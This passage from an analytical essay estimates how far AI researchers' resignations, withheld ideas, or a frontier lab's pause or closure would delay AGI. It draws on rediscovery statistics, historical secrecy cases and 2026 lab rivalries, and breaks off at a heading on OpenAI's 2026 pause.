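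Easy replacement makes this argument stronger. If a worried researcher's replacement is 90 per cent as productive, the lab loses only a tenth of the leaver's research. But if only one in ten of the available candidates shares the worry, there is a nine in ten chance that the lab ends up with one fewer cautious employee.

Still, one cautious employee is a small part of a large lab. If 200 of its 1,000 researchers are worried, the departure of one reduces their share from 20 per cent to 19.9. 307th describes the damage if all worried people withdraw, which should be weighed against the slowdown from all of them withdrawing, not against the hour or less of delay that one person accounts for.

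Influence isn't spread evenly either. One contributor to 80,000 Hours' anonymous advice favours taking a very senior capabilities job to press for safety, but opposes taking a junior one. That makes the choice harder for senior researchers, since their work is also likely to speed up AI the most.

Steven Byrnes, replying to 307th, accepted that each of these downsides is real but objected to settling the question for everyone. He said that someone who joins OpenAI to push for safety while speeding up AI as little as possible should check after a while what they are actually working on, whether they are pushing for anything, and whether colleagues are influencing their views in ways they wouldn't endorse. 307th answered that most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about timelines altogether. Another commenter pointed out that some actions speed up AI a great deal for a tiny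 benefit to safety, and that people can't recognise those cases if they have decided in advance to ignore them.

Byrnes's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, at least for a single resignation. The delay from one departure can range from minutes to days, and the loss of influence varies at least as much. A person who designs training runs and never raises safety with anyone loses very little influence by leaving.

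OpenAI's record suggests that even organised groups of cautious staff have limited influence. The company publicly promised 20 per cent of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Several senior members left in spring 2024, citing a lack of support, and the team had reportedly not received the promised computing power. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term risks had left (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*).

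There is some evidence on the other side. 80,000 Hours believes Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies. It also reports in its more recent guide that current OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. These are changes in policy, and neither shows that cautious staff made a lab build AI more slowly.

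Working at a lab may also make people less cautious. Another contributor to the anonymous advice has seen staff at capabilities labs come to believe that alignment will be fairly easy, and blames much of this on motivated reasoning and social conformity. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Holly Elmore (2025), who campaigns for a pause in AI development, calls people who expect to influence these companies from inside "deluded" and tells them to quit. If she is right, 307th's argument is much weaker, because the worried employees would stop worrying whether or not their colleagues resigned.

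People who join a lab are also unavailable to work elsewhere. A critic discussing *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* argued that encouraging ethically motivated people to work at AI companies had weakened academia's ability to criticise those companies and advise governments.

Joe Carlsmith thought through many of these objections before he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025. His job was to help design the character of its Claude models and the document that sets out how they should behave. This isn't capabilities research in the usual sense, but most of his reasoning applies to anyone who is worried about AI and considering a lab job. He considered himself especially well suited to the work and wanted to see at first hand how labs make decisions. Besides the possibility that Anthropic does more harm than good, Carlsmith discusses these objections:

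- People who want to restrain AI development should do it from outside, because companies have strong incentives to resist. He supports restraint, but thinks the world also needs progress on making AI safe, and that insiders can promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger.
- Anthropic already employs too much of the available safety talent. He accepts that he is adding to the problem.
- A lab might limit what he can say. He agreed with Anthropic that he needs its approval only for writing specifically about his work there, and says he would treat losing the ability to write publicly as a strong reason to leave.
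- Colleagues and shares in the company might change his judgement. He plans to stay in touch with people who disagree and to keep his finances in a state that would let him leave.
- His joining might lead people to trust Anthropic too much. He therefore states publicly that the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

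One reader called Carlsmith's post a full justification for not working at Anthropic that somehow reached the opposite conclusion. Another thought he had weighed the objections differently. Carlsmith does not estimate how much sooner AGI would arrive because of him or Anthropic. His own effect on the timing is probably tiny, and his case for going rests on safety work that he hopes to do better than the person Anthropic would otherwise have hired. He also considers whether his choice is tied to other people's, which would make it more than one person's decision.

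### Resignations as warnings

A resignation can affect the date of AGI even if the lab replaces the person perfectly, because a public warning could help bring about regulation. If that regulation would delay AGI by six months, or about 4,400 hours, a warning that raises its chance by one in 4,400 adds an hour of expected delay. If replacement has cut the direct delay from someone's departure to six minutes, the warning needs to raise the chance by only one in 44,000 to match it, so it could easily matter more than the lost work.

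A public resignation could also speed up AGI. A researcher who says that AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity may persuade investors that it is worth more than they thought, or persuade governments that they must not fall behind. Nobody can observe a change of one in 4,400 in the chance that a law passes, so nobody knows the size or direction of any particular resignation's effect.

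Many of the best-known warnings came from people who weren't doing capabilities research. Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, announced his departure in January 2025 and called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble". Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Coxon is unusual in having worked on pretraining. Some resignations have other motives. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users, which are reasons to change a product rather than to delay AGI.

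Whether people listen to a warning about AI depends partly on what the person giving it did before. 307th argued in a post that Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two computer scientists who warn about AI, are credible because they had published important AI research. A critic of the post thought their independence from the top labs mattered more. Hinton had both advantages after he left Google. A student who never enters the field has the independence but not the reputation, so refusing to join is likely to be a weaker signal than resigning later. But building a reputation like Hinton's takes years of work that advances AI.

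Some evidence suggests that public attention to departures can change a company's rules. Before May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry. The change makes it easier for people who leave later to give warnings, but it doesn't slow research. The resignations from the Superalignment team that spring also led OpenAI to dissolve the team, a result less welcome to those who left.

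Adler's warning didn't visibly slow OpenAI down either. Nolan reports that on the day Adler published it, Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some releases because of a new model from DeepSeek. This gives some idea of how much stronger the pressure from a competitor was than that from Adler's warning.

The clearest case of threatened departures changing a frontier lab's decision came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for alleged dishonesty. Many employees threatened to leave, and Altman appeared willing to take them to Microsoft. Within five days he was back in charge, and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

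## Whether someone else would have found the same idea

When researchers leave, the field loses their labour and the ideas they would have had. It also loses an idea when a researcher who stays keeps it secret. In both cases, the delay to AGI depends on how long someone else takes to have the same idea and on what the field loses in the meantime.

### A model of the wait

Suppose that m other groups are working on a problem, and that each would find a certain idea at an average rate of r times a year. If the rate is constant, the chance that none of them has found it after t years is e^(−mrt), and the expected wait is

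1 / (m × r)

With five groups, each finding the idea at a rate of 0.4 a year, the expected wait is six months. For a single group, it would be two and a half years. The actual wait could easily be far from the average. Half the time, one of the five finds the idea within about four months, but about one time in seven, none of them finds it within a year.

A researcher who has just had an idea rarely knows how many others are close to it. A few neglected ideas can greatly raise the average time before someone else finds the same idea. Suppose five groups are pursuing each of nine ideas, and the average wait for one of them to find a given idea is six months. Only one group might find a tenth idea, and its average wait is 20 years. The average across all ten ideas is then nearly two and a half years.

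Growth in the field shortens the longest waits most. If the number of groups doubles every year, the neglected idea has a 50% chance of being found within three and a half years, compared with 14 years if the number stays the same.

### What the field loses while it waits

Some ideas produce a one-off gain in efficiency, such as a method that makes training 1 per cent cheaper. If the field finds the method six months late, its models are slightly worse for six months and then catch up completely, because all other research has carried on as before. This delays AGI only if AGI would otherwise have arrived during those six months.

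When a tool that speeds up other research arrives late, the field stays behind even after somebody else builds it, because the extra research it would have made possible in the meantime is still undone. For example, if better software for running experiments would make all AI progress 2 per cent faster, going without it for six months leaves the field about four days behind. That is nearly 90 times the delay from losing one average researcher in the earlier example.

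The delay can be even longer when the missing idea is one that much later work builds on, as the transformer was, because nobody can start that work until somebody has the idea. If there is no other route to AGI, the delay could be as long as it takes someone else to find the idea. It therefore matters a lot whether another team would have matched Alec Radford's work on GPT within a month.

Most researchers mainly produce small gains, so rediscovery greatly reduces the effect of their leaving. Suppose a researcher who leaves would have found one-off gains at a steady rate over the four years before AGI, and others find each one six months later on average. When AGI arrives, the field is missing only the gains from the last six months, an eighth of the total. This reduces the one-hour delay to about eight minutes.

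That discount may be too large. Other groups have to use their own time and chips to find each idea, so rediscovery slows the field unless they were going to do that work anyway. The labour elasticity may also already partly account for duplicated work.

### How often two people have the same idea

Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of simultaneous discovery in 1922, although Michaël Bikard, who studies such "idea twins", writes in INSEAD Knowledge that critics attacked the list for being vague about what counts as the same idea. In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that single discoveries are "the exception requiring distinctive explanation" (quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014)).

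Merton collected 264 cases of multiple discovery, and Dean Keith Simonton later collected 1,434. Merton's model assumes that the number of people who make a discovery follows a Poisson distribution, as it would if many scientists each had a small, independent chance of making it. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found that in both collections and two newer datasets, a few discoveries have far more independent discoverers than the model predicts. No single rate of rediscovery therefore fits every idea.

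Li and colleagues still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable. They cite, for example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who reformulated Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of mathematics in different ways in 1936 and 1937. If Turing had not published his version, the field would have used Church's, and this would have changed how people thought about computation more than when they could start studying it.

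Collections like these, however long, can't show what proportion of ideas were discovered independently by more than one person, because they leave out ideas that only one person found. Estimating that proportion requires starting with all the ideas in a field.

Records from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, come close to showing whether someone else would have found the same result. Researchers deposit finished structures in a shared database that keeps them hidden until publication, so two teams can work out the same protein's structure without knowing about each other. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of the 67,297 projects in the database for that period.

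Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the chance that a rival would publish first while a team's submitted paper was waiting to appear in print. The average answer was 27 per cent, but the actual chance was about 3 per cent. If AI researchers overestimate their rivals in the same way, they will be too quick to assume that somebody else was about to have their idea.

Counts of independent discovery are also low in other fields. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, describes a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics in which 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. From this, Clancy estimates that the risk of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5 per cent. Among 6.3 million successful American patent applications, he finds at most 1,329 formal disputes over who invented something first,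 or 0.02 per cent.

Clancy calculates that if other people have a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing an idea in any given year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody does so within 20 years. This probably underestimates the speed of rediscovery, at least for proteins, because Hill and Stein's 3 per cent covers only the two to six months for which a finished structure typically stays hidden. The equivalent annual rate is 6 to 18 per cent. At those rates, the average wait is between about 6 and 17 years, and the chance that nobody finds the structure within 20 years is between 3 and 30 per cent. Even the shorter wait is many times longer than the six months in the example.

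More people look for an idea when it is obviously important. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) models scientific competition and predicts that the most promising projects attract the most rivals. Clancy reports that the busiest cluster of similar proteins in Hill and Stein's data received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that nobody finds it within 20 years is 12 per cent.

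Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of delay are those that turn out to be important but don't look important beforehand. Few people pursue them, so if one person gives up, it may be a long time before anyone else tries. Researchers noticed the wider uses of next-word prediction only gradually, so it may have been an idea of this kind.

A low count of independent discoveries of the same idea doesn't prove that ideas are hard to rediscover, because once a result is public, people who would have found it a year later read about it and work on something else. The best evidence of what they would have found on their own comes from periods when groups of scientists lost contact with each other.

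During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and research on the two sides diverged instead of producing the same results in parallel. When contact with Soviet mathematicians became easier around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis learned that they had done a lot of work on the kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years. But Clancy notes that it is far from clear that access to Soviet work greatly improved American mathematics, perhaps because Americans had already found the most important ideas themselves.

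The evidence from AI is mixed. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, lists 14 features of neural networks that different groups each invented three to five times, including attention, the central mechanism of the transformer. However, Spiro included only features with at least three inventors, so the list has the same problem as the older collections. The inventors also worked in different branches of AI but could read each other's papers.

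Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, examined 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that simultaneous discoveries looked much rarer than in physics. This may be because preprints circulate so quickly in AI that a team close behind reads the first paper and cites it, so its own discovery is never recorded as independent.

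The time before someone else finds the same idea may also be getting shorter. *More of the same?* (2026) compares papers in eight fields, including machine learning, and identifies 139 pairs from 2025 that express essentially the same idea, more than five times the annual average for 2015 to 2020. The method compares texts, so some of the increase could come from copying. There is also no reason to think most of these ideas matter much.

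### How quickly others matched o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning and published few details of the training, but it announced that the approach worked and that results improved with more training and more time spent reasoning.

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI previewed o1. Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, writes that R1 matched o1 at a small fraction of the price. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published its paper on Kimi k1.5 a few hours after R1's release, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*. Moonshot also claimed to have matched o1. Longport describes k1.5 as Moonshot's third reasoning model in three months, after one for mathematics in November and one for images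 in December.

This looks like good evidence that others would soon have found the idea. Moonshot had a reasoning model for mathematics within about two months of OpenAI's announcement, which is little time to build one from nothing. Both Chinese companies also settled on fairly simple forms of reinforcement learning, without Monte Carlo tree search, a more elaborate technique that many researchers had expected to need.

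The other possibility is that they learned from OpenAI's release which approach to pursue. In the debate about whether Anthropic should stop its work, one participant accepted that many people had been experimenting with reinforcement learning on chains of thought, but argued that they invested heavily in it only after OpenAI had shown that it worked. Sam Altman similarly wrote that it is "(relatively) easy to copy" something that already works (quoted in International Intrigue), though he has an obvious interest in presenting OpenAI as the originator.

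The waiting-time model gives a rough test. If five rivals had each had a rate of 0.4 a year for finding the method, the chance that at least two would find it within 130 days of OpenAI's preview would have been about 13 per cent. So either the rivals were already much closer than that, or the preview sped them up. If they were much closer, it is a little surprising that none of them released a comparable model before OpenAI.

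DeepSeek may also have copied more than the general idea. OpenAI said it had proof that DeepSeek had used distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, the US government's AI adviser at the time, repeated the claim without detailing the evidence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said instead that DeepSeek had come up with new ideas and built on published work.

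Both main explanations are probably partly right. Earlier experiments let rivals follow quickly, and the release persuaded them to do it then. Four months is therefore better read as a minimum for how long the field would have waited if nobody at OpenAI had pursued the idea. OpenAI must also have had the method for some time before it released the preview, so the gap between the discoveries is longer still.

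The size of the delay depends on how long the field would have taken to find the same idea. If reasoning models made AI progress 10 per cent faster, a figure chosen only for illustration, going without them for four months would delay AGI by 12 days, and going without them for a year would delay it by about five weeks.

### Szilard and the uranium papers

Physicists faced a similar choice in 1939. Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but he didn't know which element would sustain one. In January 1939, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that they had split uranium atoms. If each split released spare neutrons, they could split more atoms, and a bomb might be possible.

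In early February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to suggest that physicists keep any such result to themselves. A month later, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons at Columbia University, as did Enrico Fermi's group there. The Columbia physicists held back their papers, but Joliot's team had reached the same result, and *Nature* published it on 18 March. Szilard and his allies asked the French to withhold further work, but they refused, and the Columbia papers appeared in April.

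Columbia gained about two weeks by withholding its results. Hahn and Strassmann's paper had made it obvious to nuclear physicists that the next question was how many neutrons each split releases, and at least three groups had the equipment to answer it. Joliot's team published an estimate in April. Within days, two physicists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

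Secrecy worked better a year later, when Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish their finding that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons and so would suit a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured the same property in early 1941 and got a figure that was much too high, probably because of impurities. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much the error mattered, since pure graphite would also have been expensive and the project never had a high priority. But it shows that a competent group can look for a result and miss it. An estimate of the delay based on the number of groups at work may therefore be too short.

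Researchers can also reveal secret work by ceasing to publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

### MIRI's secrecy

MIRI's 2018 policy applied this kind of secrecy to safety research. MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. The main reasons were that AGI might arrive soon and that MIRI's work might help others build it.

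According to *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, MIRI's researchers were guarded even in private conversations with others in the field. They feared that the way Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two leading figures at MIRI, thought about problems would spread to other safety researchers and from them to OpenAI, where it would speed up capabilities. A participant quoted in the post later called them "overly cautious" and came to believe that they had lacked the evidence for this fear and should have shared more.

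MIRI's silence delayed AGI only if it withheld an idea that was useful for capabilities, that would have reached a leading lab if shared, and that the lab wouldn't soon have found itself. Suppose each condition has a one in ten chance of being met, independently of the others, and that sharing an idea that meets all three would bring AGI six months closer. Keeping an idea secret then delays AGI by an average of a little over four hours. That is a longer delay than an average researcher causes by leaving the field, but the figure depends entirely on guesses that nobody outside MIRI can check.

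Steven Byrnes is willing to stay silent because he expects somebody else to publish any idea that AGI requires. If he is right, silence does little permanent harm to safety research, but it also delays AGI little when others are close to finding the same idea.

If a researcher withholds an idea that is useful for both safety and capabilities, the two fields may wait very different lengths of time for someone else to find it. Suppose 50 groups might find its use for capabilities and only two might find its use for safety, each group at a rate of 0.04 a year. Capabilities researchers would wait six months on average, while safety researchers would wait twelve and a half years unless somebody told them. The case for withholding an idea is stronger when it has little to do with safety and few people are close to finding it. Byrnes decides case by case, and says he never knows whether he has decided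 correctly.

### What labs already keep to themselves

Secrecy between labs also limits whose rediscovery of an idea can help a given lab. Suppose the five groups in the first example work at five different labs, and none of the labs publishes or leaks anything. If one lab is ahead and will build AGI first, only its own group can help it, so the expected wait rises from six months to two and a half years. In practice, staff change jobs and products reveal something about how they work, so the wait should be somewhere between the two.

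This matters less if private ideas contribute little to a lab's lead. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure that contribution using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, its release date and the company that made it. If a company's models consistently scored better than their compute and release date would predict, the team attributed the difference to the company's own know-how.

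Company differences accounted for 14 to 34 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the models included. At the frontier, training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The best model at the end of the period had used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best at the start, while improvements shared across the industry had the effect of only a further 7.5-fold increase.

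These figures suggest that one withheld idea rarely decides which lab has the best model. They also fit the evidence that many algorithmic gains depend on scale. But they are a poor measure of how much a lab gains from a temporary secret, because Mertens and colleagues give each company one constant advantage for the whole period. If a lab has a new method for six months before its rivals find it, the benefit may appear instead in the 32 to 47 per cent of the variation that the team attributes to individual models.

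The frontier result also relies on outsiders' estimates of the compute used to train proprietary models such as GPT-4.5. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, including o1, because the team had no data on the compute they use while reasoning. The study therefore misses most of the effect of the method behind these models, which was the best-known secret of the period. When the team added ten reasoning models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although scale remained the largest factor.

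Private methods don't keep competitors behind for long. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that cheaper open models have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. Some of the open models' developers probably rediscovered the proprietary methods. Others may have reached the same performance in a different way, in which case the original idea could stay secret without delaying competitors.

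## What happens if a whole lab stops

When a lab stops working towards AGI, other labs carry on, so the delay depends mainly on how soon one of them would build it.

### The earliest of several dates

Suppose each lab would reach AGI on a certain date if it kept working. Call these dates T₁, T₂ and so on. AGI arrives on the earliest of them:

arrival = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

If lab 1 stops, T₁ drops off the list. This changes the arrival date only if T₁ was the earliest, in which case AGI arrives on the next date instead. So

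expected delay = chance that the lab would be first × average gap to the next lab when it is first

If a lab has a 60 per cent chance of reaching AGI first, and would on average be three months ahead of the next lab when it did, its exit causes an expected delay of 1.8 months, or about 55 days. In the 40 per cent of cases where another lab would have been first anyway, its exit causes no delay.

Adding up the effects of individual researchers can give a very different answer. If the lab has 1,000 average researchers and the absence of each delays AGI by 63 minutes, the total is 44 days. That happens to be close to the 55 days expected from the whole lab's exit. But the total would also be 44 days for a lab of the same size with only a 10 per cent chance of being first and a one-month gap, and the expected delay from that lab's exit is three days.

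Adding up the delays from each lab stopping alone can also give the wrong total for several labs stopping together. Suppose lab A would reach AGI in January 2030, lab B in April 2030 and lab C in January 2032. If only A stops, AGI is delayed by three months, and if only B stops, it isn't delayed at all. If both stop, it is delayed by two years.

A lab may also pause and then resume. If it would have reached AGI first, the delay is the length of the pause or the gap to the next lab, whichever is shorter. With a three-month gap, a two-week pause delays AGI by two weeks, while a one-year pause delays it by three months.

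### How the other labs would change

The formula assumes that the other labs' dates stay the same. They probably wouldn't, because labs copy each other, compete for the same resources and put pressure on each other.

Labs that are behind learn from the leader's releases, as the Chinese labs may have done when they followed o1 with their own reasoning models. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reports that a growing number of the customers for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are Chinese labs hoping to extract its capabilities. A three-month lag therefore describes a follower that can study the leader's products, and it would be longer if the follower couldn't.

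Suppose the leading lab is four years from AGI and stops today. The follower can use existing releases to reach the leader's present position in three months, but then has to do four years' worth of work alone. If it works at 80 per cent of its former speed, this work takes five years, so AGI arrives 15 months late rather than three months late. A lab that would never have reached AGI first can also affect the date, because its exit deprives the eventual winner of ideas to copy.

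The 80 per cent figure is an illustration. It would be right if algorithms supplied half of the follower's progress and two-fifths of that half came from studying the leader. Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explained most of the performance of frontier models, which suggests that a follower with plenty of chips might lose less than a fifth of its speed.

A lab that closes for good also frees resources for its rivals. If the leader has 30 per cent of the field's chips, the runner-up has 20 per cent, and the runner-up gets half of the leader's chips, its supply rises by 75 per cent. Training compute at the frontier grows about 4.5-fold a year, so this increase equals four and a half months of normal growth. Since computing power accounts for about half of progress, the extra chips advance the runner-up by a little over two months. The three-month gap shrinks to less than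 one month, and the expected delay falls from 1.8 months to about two weeks.

Customers would move as well. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), citing Time magazine, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion and OpenAI's at about $40 billion. If Anthropic closed and half of its revenue went to OpenAI, OpenAI's revenue would rise by about 80 per cent. OpenAI would need time to turn that money into working chips, but investors would probably lend against it at once. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that even talk of slowing down can unsettle buyers.

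If the leading lab shut down, its staff could take its methods to the runner-up, which might then close most of the gap within months. A lab that only pauses keeps its chips and most of its people, so its rivals gain much less.

Losing a competitor might also leave the other labs in less of a hurry. In 2023, a forum commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought AGI three to five months closer over a nine-month period, mainly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. Someone replied that with many companies in the field, there is plenty of pressure whatever any one of them does. The commenter answered that almost no one else was close to OpenAI at the time.

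That exchange depends on the number of close rivals, which has grown since 2023. But one strong competitor can still change what a lab works on. According to 爱范儿, after Anthropic won over developers and businesses with its coding tools, OpenAI cut back its Sora video project and Atlas browser and moved staff and chips to Codex, its own coding product. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have used more of its computing power for video. If the loss of a rival made the remaining labs 5 per cent slower, AGI that was four years away would come two and a half months later, more than the 1.8 months in the basic example.

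Like a public resignation, a lab's decision to stop could also make others hurry. One forum participant argued that a major lab shutting down for safety reasons would signal to every government that AGI is real and powerful.

### How far behind the other labs are

The gap between the two leading American companies seems small. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June 2026, and OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models a month later. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. If that claim is accurate, OpenAI took at most three months to overtake Fable 5. Release dates also depend on safety checks and commercial plans, so they only roughly show which company was ahead in research.

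A commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal, estimated that second-tier companies lag the leaders by two to five months. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score, 160, while Meta's Muse Spark had 155 and xAI's Grok 4.20 had 154. The commenter put the leaders' rate of improvement at 13.6 points a year. At that rate, Meta's five-point deficit amounts to 4.4 months and xAI's six-point deficit to 5.3 months. However, Meta had released its model one month earlier and xAI three months earlier, and both companies had presumably made progress since. Subtracting those months gives a lag of 3.4 months for Meta and 2.3 months for xAI.

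The best recent figures are for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from general benchmark scores in December that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) gives a longer lag for cybersecurity in October. A model can do well on general tests but lag on harder or more specialised work, so a single figure can leave out a weakness that matters for AGI.

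The lag of open-weight models is only a proxy for the gap between the first lab to reach AGI and the second. The runner-up is probably another closed lab, which may be closer to the leader than any developer of open models. But comparisons of released models leave out what labs have in-house. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that five days after Astra's release, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. If followers can't study such a model, their true lag may be longer than the lag in public scores.

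The lag between labs may also change before one of them reaches AGI. Suppose two labs are exactly level today, and the date each would reach AGI has a standard deviation of six months because of events particular to that lab, such as a failed training run or a lucky idea. If those events are independent and the dates follow a normal distribution, the average gap between the two dates is 6.8 months. Each lab has a 50 per cent chance of being first, and its exit delays AGI only if it would have been first, so the average delay from either lab's exit is 3.4 months.

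If the standard deviation is only one month, the expected delay is 17 days. Uncertainty that affects both labs equally, such as how hard AGI is to build, doesn't change the gap between their dates.

Many people in the industry nevertheless argue that stopping alone is too risky for any lab. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that everyone might be safer if all the labs slowed down, but a lab that slows down alone risks losing to the others. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". These arguments are about who would be ahead after a pause, and they don't imply that the delay would be zero. If every American lab stopped, the delay would be at least as long as the Chinese labs needed to catch up and then finish the work without American models to study.

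### If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped

Some people expect a far longer delay if several labs stop. In the forum debate about whether Anthropic should stop, one participant thought it plausible that AGI would come five to ten years later if just Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stopped. The participant saw no strong evidence that anyone else was pursuing AGI nearly as effectively. In their view, most startups were not making a serious attempt, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were largely following the three leaders, and Yann LeCun's work at Meta would not lead to AGI. On this view, even one lab's exit is valuable because it makes the other two more likely to stop.

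An older forum discussion gives a deeper reason to expect a long delay. One participant argued that the leading labs were founded by people who took AGI seriously when most researchers avoided the subject and investors had little interest in it. Many of these founders hoped to build it safely before somebody else built it carelessly. On this view, a company that only wanted profit would instead have made whatever small product improvements paid best, and would have reached AGI eventually, but perhaps a few decades later.

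The participant compared AGI to the Manhattan Project rather than to an invention made in a basement, because it needs talented people, billions of dollars and leaders who believe in a distant goal, all in one organisation. If the first such organisations closed, another company with money and engineers might still lack the conviction to continue their work.

Opponents replied that Meta and a startup called Inflection AI were already large players, that wealthy investors now believed in AGI, and that employees of the labs that closed would start new companies. They added that investors could be patient, as they had waited more than ten years for Uber to make a profit. The participant answered that some of these employees would be good researchers but poor managers, and that many new startups competing for funding would make slower progress than a few large labs.

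Another objection was that inventions appear once the necessary technology exists, whoever is working on them. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, reached the patent office with the telephone just before a rival. For AI, the argument went, the necessary technology is cheap parallel computing, so as long as chipmakers sell more chips every year, somebody will use them to build AGI. The participant agreed that restricting chips would stop progress more reliably than closing labs.

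Meta's record is better evidence than the telephone, which is a weak comparison because Bell didn't need a company with billions of dollars of equipment. In the older discussion, the participant dismissed Meta as lacking a vision and unable to match GPT-4. By May 2026, according to the forum estimate, Meta was no more than four or five months behind the leader. So a large company can come close to the frontier without having led. But Meta did so while the leaders were showing what worked, so we can't tell from its record how fast it could have progressed alone.

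We can calculate how much the followers would have to slow down to produce a given delay. Suppose the three labs are four years from AGI when they stop, and the next lab takes five months to reach the point where they stopped. For AGI to come five years late, that lab would then have to work at just under half its former speed, or at less than a third for a ten-year delay.

If algorithms supply half of all progress and the remaining labs took every algorithmic improvement from the three leaders, they would slow by half once the leaders stopped. But Meta, DeepSeek and xAI do their own research, and they could hire the leaders' former staff and buy their unused chips. A ten-year delay would almost certainly also require a fall in investment, which could happen if the closures persuaded investors that AGI was too dangerous or that governments would ban it.

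Five to ten years is therefore too high a central estimate for a stop in 2026, though a delay of a year or two looks quite plausible. If the next lab worked at 80 per cent of its former speed after catching up, AGI would come 17 months late, far longer than the lag of two to five months.

The argument about believers is stronger as a claim about the past. If nobody had founded DeepMind or OpenAI, investors might have taken much longer to spend billions on AGI. But investors have now seen what large models can do, and they would still know this if those labs closed.

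Even the historical estimate has to allow for what the labs' staff would otherwise have done. Ilya Sutskever worked at Google before he co-founded OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Without these companies, many of the same people would probably have studied neural networks elsewhere, perhaps with fewer chips or less freedom.

The same correction applies if a lab closes today. Suppose 800 of its 1,000 researchers join other labs and do equally good work. The field then loses only 200 researchers, and the basic calculation gives a delay of about nine days instead of 44. The effect would be large only if the other 800 retired, changed fields or were much less productive in their new jobs.

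### OpenAI's pause in 2026

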